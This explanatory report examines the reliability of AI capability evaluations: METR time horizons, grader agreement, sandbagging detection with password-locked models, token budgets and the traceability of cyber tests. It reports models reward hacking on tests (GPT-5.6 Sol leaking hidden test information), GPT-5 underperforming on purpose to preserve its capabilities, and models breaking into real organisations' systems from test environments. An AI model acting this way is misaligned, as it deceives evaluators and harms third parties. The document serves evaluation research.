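| o3 | 94 | 78 | 121 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 60 |

The estimate for Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, although the model was the same. The switch from Vivaria to Inspect alone coincided with a small fall, which the new tasks more than offset. Some of each difference is due to chance variation between runs. In METR's task-by-task comparison, however, o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly higher under Vivaria, so the Inspect harness probably elicited slightly less of those two models' capability. On the new suite, Vivaria and Inspect gave almost the same horizons for all three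 models that METR tested on both.

The additional long tasks made the estimate for Opus 4.5 more precise, and its upper bound fell from 1,268 minutes to 729. The estimates for other models changed much more than the estimate for Opus 4.5. GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the estimate for a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes.

The estimated trend became steeper because estimated horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones. For models released since 2023, the horizon's doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131, which raises the implied growth over a year from a factor of 4.6 to a factor of 6.9. A developer using the trend to predict when a model will reach a warning level would get quite different dates from the two suites. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no rigid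 rule for selecting them.

METR notes that the new estimates generally lie within the old confidence intervals, but this is only weak reassurance. The old intervals allow for an entirely different set of tasks, while the two suites share most of their tasks, so the estimates should differ by less than the intervals permit. Even so, the new estimate for the GPT-4 version falls just below its old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes.

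### Choices of analysis

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting program. The program penalized steep slopes, a common way to keep a curve from following noise too closely, but the penalty made all the curves slightly too flat. Removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The January values in the table above predate the correction.

A small change in slope changes the estimated horizon most for strong models, because few tasks are long enough to defeat them. For example, a hypothetical model might solve 80% of 2-hour tasks, with too few longer tasks to show how quickly its success rate falls after that. Curves with slopes of 1 and 0.8 would fit the 2-hour data equally well, but the first puts the model's 50% horizon at 2 × 4 = 8 hours and the second at 2 × 4^(1/0.8), or about 11.3 hours.

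For the same reason, failures on very easy tasks can raise the 50% horizon. The standard curve gives a strong model an almost perfect success rate on tasks of a few minutes. If the model occasionally fails one, the fitting program flattens the whole curve to make that failure less improbable, and the flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR tested this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although this could only improve the model's record, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

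METR also tried about a dozen other ways to fit the data. Reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. To compare the methods, METR left out one family of tasks at a time and checked how well each method predicted the results on that family. A version that gives every model the same slope predicted best, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information.

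The choice of tasks can matter just as much. About 15% of the suite is public, so an evaluator could reasonably leave those tasks out in case a model had seen them in training. For most models this changes the 50% horizon by 5–10%, but for Opus 4.6 it cuts the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all the difference comes from RE-Bench, a group of five long machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply good at this type of task, and that the drop shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the result.

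The exact number of hours estimated for the strongest models is therefore very sensitive to analysis choices. Most of METR's alternative analyses gave estimates within the published intervals, but mainly because those intervals are so wide.

### Uncertain human times

METR fits the curve as if the length of each task were known exactly, but it has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more and uses estimates for the other 26.

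METR compared the times of people who had completed the same task and concluded that 80% of single attempts are within about a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Under METR's noise model, averaging three people's times would reduce the first factor from about three to about 1.8.

Errors of this size don't cancel out. Tasks rank among the longest partly because they are long and partly because somebody overestimated them, so their true lengths are probably shorter on average than estimated. To gauge the effect, METR added artificial noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This suggests that correcting for the noise would lower Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by about 25–40% under the standard method. METR warns against relying on the figure because backward extrapolation is very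 uncertain.

A different correction raises the horizon estimates instead. METR averages only successful human attempts. If many people give up on a hard task and a few quick ones finish, the average understates how long a typical professional would need. An outside analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), included the failed attempts in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and got horizons 28–47% longer. The analysis deserves some caution because its author is pseudonymous and AI wrote nearly all of the code, but the direction of the effect makes sense.

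ErnestScribbler also found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that lengthens all horizons by the same percentage leaves the doubling time unchanged. The doubling time would be wrong if the error grew with task length, for instance because METR had assigned stronger professionals to the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

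### The scoring of cheating

The largest changes have come from how METR scores cheating. OpenAI reported that disallowing reward hacking roughly halved GPT-5.4's time-horizon estimate of about 13 hours. The problem was much worse with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard harness. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon under three scoring rules:

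| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

Each rule is defensible but has a clear fault. Counting the attempts as failures gives no credit for work the model didn't do, but the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut had not been there. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it avoided. Leaving them out removed all the data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative, so this rule is less neutral than it looks. Its upper bound is 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

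The confidence interval for the standard rule ends at 40 hours, so it includes neither of the other two estimates. The bootstrap resamples tasks and attempts but keeps the verdict on each attempt fixed. The interval therefore leaves out uncertainty about scoring, which was much larger here than uncertainty about sampling.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The trend is the weaker evidence, because the evaluation was meant to detect a model that had jumped well ahead of the trend.

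Evaluators could reduce the problem by closing the loopholes and repeating the affected runs. METR also believes the harness prompts and the exact wording of a task affect how often models cheat, so clearer rules might help. With either remedy, someone would still have to decide which attempts count as cheating.

### Agreement between graders

METR uses AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide how to score them. METR's tracker doesn't include how often these reviewers agree, though their decisions could move the time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 11 hours to more than 270.

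The simplest measure of agreement is the share of runs on which two reviewers give the same verdict. It can be misleading, because two people who label runs at random will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the following invented example, reviewers A and B each judge two batches of 100 runs.

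| Batch | Both say cheating | Only A | Only B | Neither | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that a filter flagged | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| Runs picked at random | 5 | 5 | 5 | 85 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |

In the random batch, each reviewer calls 10 runs cheating and 90 legitimate. They would agree by chance on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of the runs, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. The low value reflects a real problem, since the reviewers agree on only 5 of the 15 runs that either called cheating. If they had agreed on only 1 cheating run and each had flagged 9 others that the other reviewer called legitimate, raw agreement would still be 82%, but kappa would be 0.

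Published evaluations often omit this correction. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected figure. Caban chose the papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, so the share across the field may be lower.

Cohen's kappa is suitable only when the same two graders judge every item. For larger or changing groups, Caban recommends related measures such as Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. None of these suits repeated runs of a single model, because there is no second grader. An AI grader can be very consistent across runs and still disagree with other graders. Caban had three AI models classify the same 55 papers five times each. When identifying which agreement statistic a paper reported, Alibaba's Qwen3 was 98% stable across its five runs, but its chance-corrected agreement with Caban's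 own answers was 0.75.

Adding more AI graders doesn't necessarily help either. Caban cites a preprint by Gurram in which two people agreed at a kappa of 0.835. A single AI grader reached 0.567 against the human verdicts, and a panel of three AI graders reached only 0.432. A program that looked for matching text reached 0.049, little better than chance.

Kappa gives every run equal weight, but some runs affect a time horizon more than others. For a strong model, ten disputed verdicts on one-minute tasks may barely change the horizon, while ten on the longest tasks could change it a great deal. Calculating the horizon separately from each reviewer's verdicts and reporting both values alongside kappa would be more informative.

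### Errors over many steps

Long tasks also make results less stable by giving an agent more opportunities to go wrong. Suppose each step of a run has an independent 1% chance of a mistake that ruins the run. A 10-step run then succeeds with a probability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, and a 100-step run with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Halving the error rate to 0.5% raises the 100-step probability to about 61%, so a harness that is slightly more reliable at each step can produce a much higher score on long tasks.

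Faults in the test equipment accumulate in the same way. If a tool breaks at one step in a thousand, about 39% of 500-step runs will hit at least one fault. METR says it often has to restart runs because its infrastructure has broken or a task needs fixing. Similarly, an AI grader that judges each step correctly 98% of the time will get all 20 steps of a run right in only about 67% of cases.

Real agents can recover from mistakes, so the simple calculation is too pessimistic. If an agent notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, its effective error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and it finishes about 90% of 100-step runs. This is one reason retries and memory in the harness matter so much.

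METR's data also don't fit a constant error rate. If the number of steps grew in proportion to human time and every step were equally likely to fail, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6 it is about a tenth. This is probably partly because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty. GPT-5's results suggest such variation, since it always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at others.

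Caban applies a similar multiplication to the evaluation pipeline. If task design preserves 70% of the validity, simulation 80% and grading 75%, the product is 42%. Caban presents this as a heuristic, and it is useful as a warning, but the three factors are different kinds of measure, so their product isn't the probability that the result is right.

### A repeatable result can still be invalid

Before March 2026, anyone could have run METR's published code on its public data and obtained the horizons METR had reported. The horizons of recent models would still have been too high, because the code contained the unwanted penalty. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) makes the general point that people want reliable estimates of capabilities, and that a reliable benchmark is only a means to that end.

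The central question about the time horizon's construct validity is whether human time is a good measure of how hard a task is for an AI model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with results from 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks, letting the relationship between human time and AI difficulty take almost any shape. The relationship was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was hardly more difficult for the systems than a 2-minute one. Elsewhere it was close to the straight line that METR assumes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore took a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Repeating the measurement would not reveal this, since METR would get the same horizons again.

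Critics also doubt that the tasks represent real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a small and biased sample of people. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay of November 2026, OpenAI's data on its own research tasks show much slower growth between June and October than METR's trend would predict. METR accepts part of this criticism and has found that performance is substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. In a January note for METR (2026), one of the method's main authors wrote that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support.

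METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds robustness checks and diagnostics for the time horizon. It also includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers, who scored the designs, judged none of them useful.

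Such tasks are closer to real research, but no program can score them, so the results depend on human judgement. Kappa would not help with a result like this one, because if two graders reject every design, the agreement expected by chance is 100% and the formula divides zero by zero. The same scores could come from poor designs or from graders who are too strict. An evaluator could distinguish the two by including some unlabelled designs already known to be useful and checking whether the graders judge them useful.

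## Sensitivity: testing evaluations on models with a known hidden ability

When an evaluation finds no dangerous capability, either the model lacks the capability or the evaluation has missed it. How much a clean result is worth depends on the evaluation's sensitivity, its chance of catching a dangerous model. Suppose evaluators think before the test that a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and their evaluation has a specificity of 95%, so it wrongly flags 5% of harmless models. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that the model is dangerous despite a clean result:

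P(dangerous | clean) = π(1 − Se) / [π(1 − Se) + (1 − π)Sp]

Here π is the chance before the test that the model has the ability, Se is the sensitivity and Sp is the specificity. If the sensitivity is 90%, the chance that the model has the ability despite a clean result is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.76), or about 2.6%. If the sensitivity is 40%, that chance is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.76), or about 13.6%, so the clean result lowers the original 20% estimate by only about a third.

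Specificity affects the interpretation of a clean result much less than sensitivity does. If specificity falls from 95% to 80%, the probability that a model with a clean result has the capability rises only to 3.0% in the first case and 15.8% in the second.

A second evaluation helps if it misses dangerous models for different reasons than the first. Two evaluations that each have 40% sensitivity and miss independently together catch 1 − 0.6², or 64%, of dangerous models. Two clean results then lower the chance that a model is dangerous to about 9%, from 13.6% after one. But if both evaluations give the model too little time to work, the second will mostly miss the same dangerous models as the first, and the chance will stay close to 13.6%.

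To estimate sensitivity, researchers have made positive controls by training a model to hide something it can do.

### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform a task well only when the prompt contained a password. Without the password, the models answered like a much weaker model. The researchers then tried to recover the ability without using the password. The score with the password shows how much ability there is to recover, so any shortfall from that score measures how much elicitation missed.

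The study distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt is reasonable only if it doesn't supply the capability itself. For example, it may ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it may not include a French dictionary. The capability is hidden from evaluators if such a prompt exists but they don't know what it is.

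The main experiments used 3,837 programming problems, 12,500 mathematics problems, 3,726 exercises in explaining a fault in a program, and 15,439 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. The locked models were small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Greenblatt and colleagues used separate problems for locking, elicitation and final scoring.

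Further training on correct worked solutions (demonstrations) was very effective. On tasks that require a long answer, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 were hardly better than 4. MMLU required a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains less information than a full solution. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, and training on mathematics could restore programming performance, even when the two had different passwords.

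The results depended heavily on the quality of the demonstrations. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models outperformed it but often stayed far below their own score with the password, however many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens an Anthropic evaluation of Claude 3, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

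They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations but needs a way to recognise correct answers. In one version, the model went through 50 rounds of writing 640 answers and training on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and fault-finding. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model so rarely got an answer right that there was little to reinforce.

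A year later, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) found a similar pattern in a 70-billion-parameter model. Prompting was unreliable, but training on one correct demonstration of the evaluation task brought every locked model to its full performance, while demonstrations of other tasks did not. Training on the evaluation task also sometimes raised the scores of models without a lock, so a higher score after training doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging.

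More recent results are less favourable to training. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares several methods of recovering a hidden ability in four versions of the Mistral model. Two versions have a password lock, and in the other two the ability was suppressed by circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing. "Base" models have had only general training, while "instruct" models have also learned to follow instructions. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

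| Elicitation method | Password, base | Password, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Further training of the whole model | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| The paper's own method, which alters links between parts of the model | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

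No method is best on all four models. Worked examples recover the hidden ability in the password-locked models but do poorly on the circuit-broken ones. Further training does well on the circuit-broken base model and badly on both password-locked models. Its results also vary widely, averaging 28.2% with a spread of about 17 points either way over five trials. An evaluator who measured sensitivity with one method and one type of lock could therefore get a misleadingly high or low estimate. It is safer to try several methods on each model and keep the best result, as a determined attacker would.

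### How far a planted lock resembles a real case

Recovering an ability that researchers deliberately locked may only show that the lock was weak. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes this point about "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a known flaw so they can study it. The paper also requires that the model still have the ability. If training has destroyed the ability, evaluators learn nothing about their methods by failing to recover it. They can check for this by measuring the model's score with the password.

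Greenblatt and colleagues list several ways in which an ability hidden by ordinary training may differ from one locked behind a password. A password lock can follow a simple rule, whereas whether a real model shows an ability may depend on context in complicated ways. Their locked models still made recognisable attempts at each task, which reinforcement learning could build on. The researchers had also trained the models specifically to be good at the hidden tasks, so the ability may have been easier to elicit than in a model that had picked it up incidentally.

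To test whether locks added late in training are unusually easy to remove, the researchers built a toy model with 18 million parameters that applied chains of simple functions to short strings of numbers. Some copies learned the full task before the lock was added, and others were trained with the lock from the start. Those trained with it from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock, though the amount was still small. This suggests that the original finding doesn't depend entirely on adding the lock late, but results from such a simple model are weak evidence about a model that might help with a cyberattack.

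Taylor and colleagues likewise warn that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning. Positive controls are therefore more informative when an evaluation fails on them than when it passes. Evaluators who can't recover a planted ability have found a definite weakness in their pipeline, but recovering it shows only that they can find abilities hidden in that way.

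The number of controls also limits what evaluators can claim. An evaluation that detects five controls out of five could still have a true sensitivity as low as 55%, since at that sensitivity it would detect all five about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). To claim at least 90% sensitivity with 95% confidence, evaluators would need it to detect 29 out of 29. Even 29 would be too few if they all came from the same original model and training recipe, because they would not be independent. Taylor and colleagues had ten models and declined to estimate a detection rate.

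### Weak harnesses and small budgets

When evaluators miss a capability, the cause is probably more often inadequate tools or too little time than a lock. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a case from CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw. With a better harness from the Naptime project, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

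Such a case can also serve as a positive control that needs no special training, because someone has already demonstrated that GPT-4 Turbo had the ability. A team could run the model on those tasks in its own harness. If the model scored near 5%, the team would know that its harness was failing to elicit most of the model's ability.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 performs better with compaction on simulated networks, which is a milder example of the same problem. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. During a long intrusion, the record of commands and results exceeds that limit, and a harness that drops the oldest part may lose a password the model found an hour earlier. Compaction replaces the older material with a summary so the model can continue.

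Compaction also lets a model use a much larger budget. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and reported gains of up to 59% from using ten times the budget. Performance rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the budget. The person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get this improvement, so an unskilled attacker could get it too.

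Larger token budgets don't help equally everywhere. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five sets of tasks with far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. The models used compaction and could submit up to 999 answers per run. In one condition, they learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other they did not. There were five runs per task in each condition. The table shows the average gain over both conditions when the budget rose from the top of its usual range to the new limit.

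| Task set | Usual budget (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
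| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the test used only 12 problems. Gains on the two software sets were small partly because the usual limits are already generous, but HealthBench scores barely moved even with more than 600 times the usual token budget. AISI suspects that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an exploit. If so, cyber evaluations are especially likely to understate a model's ability when the budget is small.

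### Why a rising score is a lower bound

McFadyen and colleagues plot the share of runs that have succeeded against the number of tokens used per run. A run that succeeds stays counted as a success, so the curve never falls. If it is still rising at the token limit, some of the failed runs would have succeeded with more tokens, so the score at that point is a minimum for what the model can do.

To judge whether a curve has levelled off, they compare the score at the limit with the score at half the limit:

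growth = [score at limit − score at half the limit] / log₁₀ 2

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in budget, and anything below 1 counts as levelling off. By this measure, all ten models that AISI tested on 71 hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

In the invented evaluation of 40 cyber tasks, suppose the model has solved 12 tasks by 10 million tokens and 14 by 20 million. Its score rises from 30% to 35%, a rate of 5 / 0.301, or about 17 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If each further doubling of the budget also added two tasks, the model would reach the threshold of 20 at 160 million tokens. This extrapolation is unreliable because the remaining tasks may be much harder, but the evaluators must now state the token budget if they report that the model is below the threshold.

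Evaluators should also ask how much a larger budget costs. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At those prices, an attempt with 160 million tokens would probably cost less than $200, which a criminal group could easily afford. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so an evaluation that stopped at 10 million would have recorded them as tasks the model could not do.

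A fixed token limit also hides more ability in the cases that matter most, which are long tasks and newer models. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the tokens a model needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions, so a limit cuts off the longest tasks first. For the leading models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated 80% time horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. Newer models gain more from a larger budget, so the upward trend in time horizons over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit. A developer who keeps the same limit will therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last.

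A flat curve is better evidence of a ceiling, but only for the harness used. A step limit or poor context handling can flatten the curve. GPT-4 Turbo might have stayed near 5% in the original harness with any number of tokens. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a larger budget still lets a model solve additional tasks.

The scoring rule can also make the curve too generous. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any of a model's submissions was correct, and scores on most of the task sets fell when they counted only the first or last submission. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, but only 9 when it didn't. A score with feedback is thus a fair minimum for a network attacker, who can usually see whether an exploit worked, but may be too high for someone who asks for advice and can't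 check it.

### How sensitivity depends on distance from the threshold

The calculation at the start of this section used a single figure for sensitivity, but sensitivity should be higher for models far above the danger threshold than for those just over it. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) gives a mathematical model of this.

They place danger on a single scale and assume that evaluators can order their tests by the level of danger each can reveal. Tests for levels above the model's true level, y, always come back negative. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which any test comes back positive, so it can fall short of y but never exceed it.

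A function r(u) describes how good the tests are at level u. Bova and colleagues call it "test sensitivity", but it is a rate of detection per unit of danger and not a probability. It applies on the condition that all the tests for higher levels have missed. If one divides the range between the threshold T and the true level y into tiny steps of width du, the chance of a miss at each step is 1 − r(u)du. Multiplying these chances together gives the probability that the evaluation fails to notice that the model has crossed the threshold:

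P(miss) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with u running from T to y

If the rate is a constant k, this becomes e^(−k(y − T)). In their illustration, the danger level y runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold T is 5. Rates of 0.5 and 2 reproduce the results they report. The probability that a model at level 10 escapes notice is e^(−2.5), or about 8%, at a rate of 0.5, and almost zero at a rate of 2.

Next, they suppose that the evaluators lack the resources to build good tests above level 6, where the rate falls to 0.1. The probability of missing the crossing is now e^(−(0.5 + 0.4)), or about 41%, for the weaker set of tests. For the stronger set, it is e^(−(2 + 0.4)), or about 9%, because that set tests thoroughly between levels 5 and 6. If the threshold itself lies in the poorly tested range, the chance of a miss can exceed 80% for both.

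These numbers are illustrative. Bova and colleagues examined published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR and concluded that it would be hard to infer real detection rates from them. Their model also leaves out false alarms and places dangers on a single scale, which real dangers don't fit neatly. The condition attached to r(u) needs care because if all the tests share a harness that loses track of context, a miss on the hard tests makes a miss on the easier ones more likely. The true detection rate is then lower than you would estimate from each test's separate record.

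Even so, the formula is useful for choosing positive controls. With a rate of 2, the evaluation catches 86% of models one unit past the threshold, 63% of those half a unit past it, and only 18% of those a tenth of a unit past it. A control whose hidden ability is far above the threshold will therefore make an evaluation look more sensitive to borderline models than it is. Researchers who build password-locked models can choose how strong the hidden ability is, so they could include some models just past the threshold. The formula also supports using safety margins. If a developer acts at a warning level below the threshold, a model that reaches the threshold is already past the warning level, so the evaluation is more likely to have caught it.

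### Can an evaluation show that a capability is absent?

Barnett and Thiergart argue that a failed evaluation can't show that a model lacks an ability. Evaluators who see a model complete a task know that it can do at least that much, but if it fails, they know only that it failed under those conditions. No principled method exists for telling whether elicitation has brought out everything the model can do. Better harnesses or further training may turn the failure into a success. A model that is weak at one part of a dangerous task might also learn that part from material it reads while working.

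A clean result can't prove that a dangerous capability is absent, but it can still be strong evidence. If an evaluation has 90% sensitivity, meaning it detects 90% of dangerous models, a clean result reduces a 20% chance of danger to 2.6%. The main disagreement is over whether anyone can know that sensitivity is 90%. Testing the evaluation on positive controls, which are models with a known hidden ability, helps estimate it, but how far one trusts the estimate depends on how closely those models resemble the model under test.

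For misuse by people, a developer can also make the narrower claim that particular attackers with particular resources could not draw the ability out of the model. In the invented case, the claim might be that a small group without professional training, spending up to $10,000 and using only the public version of the model, could not get it to solve half of the 40 tasks. Evaluators could support this by testing a version of the model without safeguards, with professional security testers, a larger budget and a stronger harness than such a group would have. They would also show that their methods recover known abilities and that the score levels off well below the threshold.

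Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle, provided that the evaluators are better than the attackers at finding and drawing out dangerous abilities. That advantage disappears if the developer publishes the model's weights, the files that contain its parameters, or if someone steals them. Evaluators can probably outdo amateurs, but may not match a government with secret resources. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that existing evaluations missed important routes to harm or drew out too little of what models could do.

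A bounded claim also goes out of date. As token prices fall, $10,000 buys more tokens, and a new harness can immediately make an old result obsolete. The developer would have to state when it will repeat the evaluation and what would lead it to do so sooner.

The narrower claim also covers only misuse. When a model might cause harm on its own, no attacker's skill or budget sets the limit.

### Deliberate underperformance

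AISI has found that models can sometimes underperform on purpose when asked to. There is also some evidence that they do so without a direct request. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed in tests to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal.

Apollo's later check on GPT-5.5 was more encouraging, since the model scored almost perfectly. It showed signs of test awareness in 52% of samples, which weakens the result. But on the task where it scored 99.6%, if the 52% refers to the same samples, the model was right in more than 99% of the samples without signs of awareness, even if all its wrong answers were among them. So GPT-5.5 also answered correctly when it showed no signs of suspecting a test. However, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

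That doubt also makes later figures hard to interpret. Forkast, a trade news outlet, reports that Apollo Research found signs of test awareness in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI gives 52% instead of 43%, possibly because the two figures come from different versions of the model or different mixes of tests. The lower rate for GPT-5.6 Sol could mean that it notices fewer tests or that it writes about them less often. Apollo's *Scheming research* reports no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models.

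In an experiment by Taylor and colleagues, a team of evaluators could not reliably distinguish models trained to underperform from ordinary ones. But an evaluator can test whether a model exceeds a capability threshold without first determining whether it is holding back. Training on a correct demonstration restored full performance in all of the underperforming models, whether or not the team had identified them, and Taylor and colleagues recommend it as a precaution for now. The training also improves some ordinary models, but this is less of a problem when testing against a threshold, because a misuser who can train the model further could obtain the same improvement.

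The precaution requires somebody who can write a correct demonstration. Security experts can do this for known types of software flaw, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can do it for a kind of attack that no human has discovered. Reinforcement learning can replace demonstrations if a program can recognise success, but it works by reinforcing the model's own successful attempts. When Greenblatt and colleagues tried it on a model locked to produce random text, they recovered none of the hidden ability, because there were no successes to reinforce.

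## Traceability: the misconfigured cyber evaluations of 2026

Evaluators need to know the conditions of a test to interpret a model's score. In the summer of 2026, several AI developers learned that a misconfiguration had left some of their cyber evaluation environments connected to the internet, although they had thought these environments were sealed off. The developers had to go back through their records to find out which runs the fault had affected.

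How well such a search works depends on traceability, which is the ability to follow a reported result back to the exact inputs and settings that produced it, and a known fault forward to every result it affected.

### The search through past runs

The evaluations were capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, a security-testing company that works for several AI developers. In these exercises, a model has to find a secret piece of information on another machine in a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt said that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Neither company noticed that the environment didn't match the prompt.

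Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a separate incident in which its models had left an isolated test environment. Anthropic examined 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Within a day, it found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. The earliest incident dated from April, and Anthropic could search that far back because it generally stores the transcripts of its benchmark runs.

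Anthropic had relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, but in August, while gathering material for an independent investigation by METR, it discovered a set that the agents had missed. This set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic reported it in September. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of evaluation and training. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) to Claude for review. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

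The four known incidents served as positive controls for the scan. Four controls are too few to show that the scan has high sensitivity, and because all four came from tests built by the same company, they are weak evidence that it would catch a different kind of fault.

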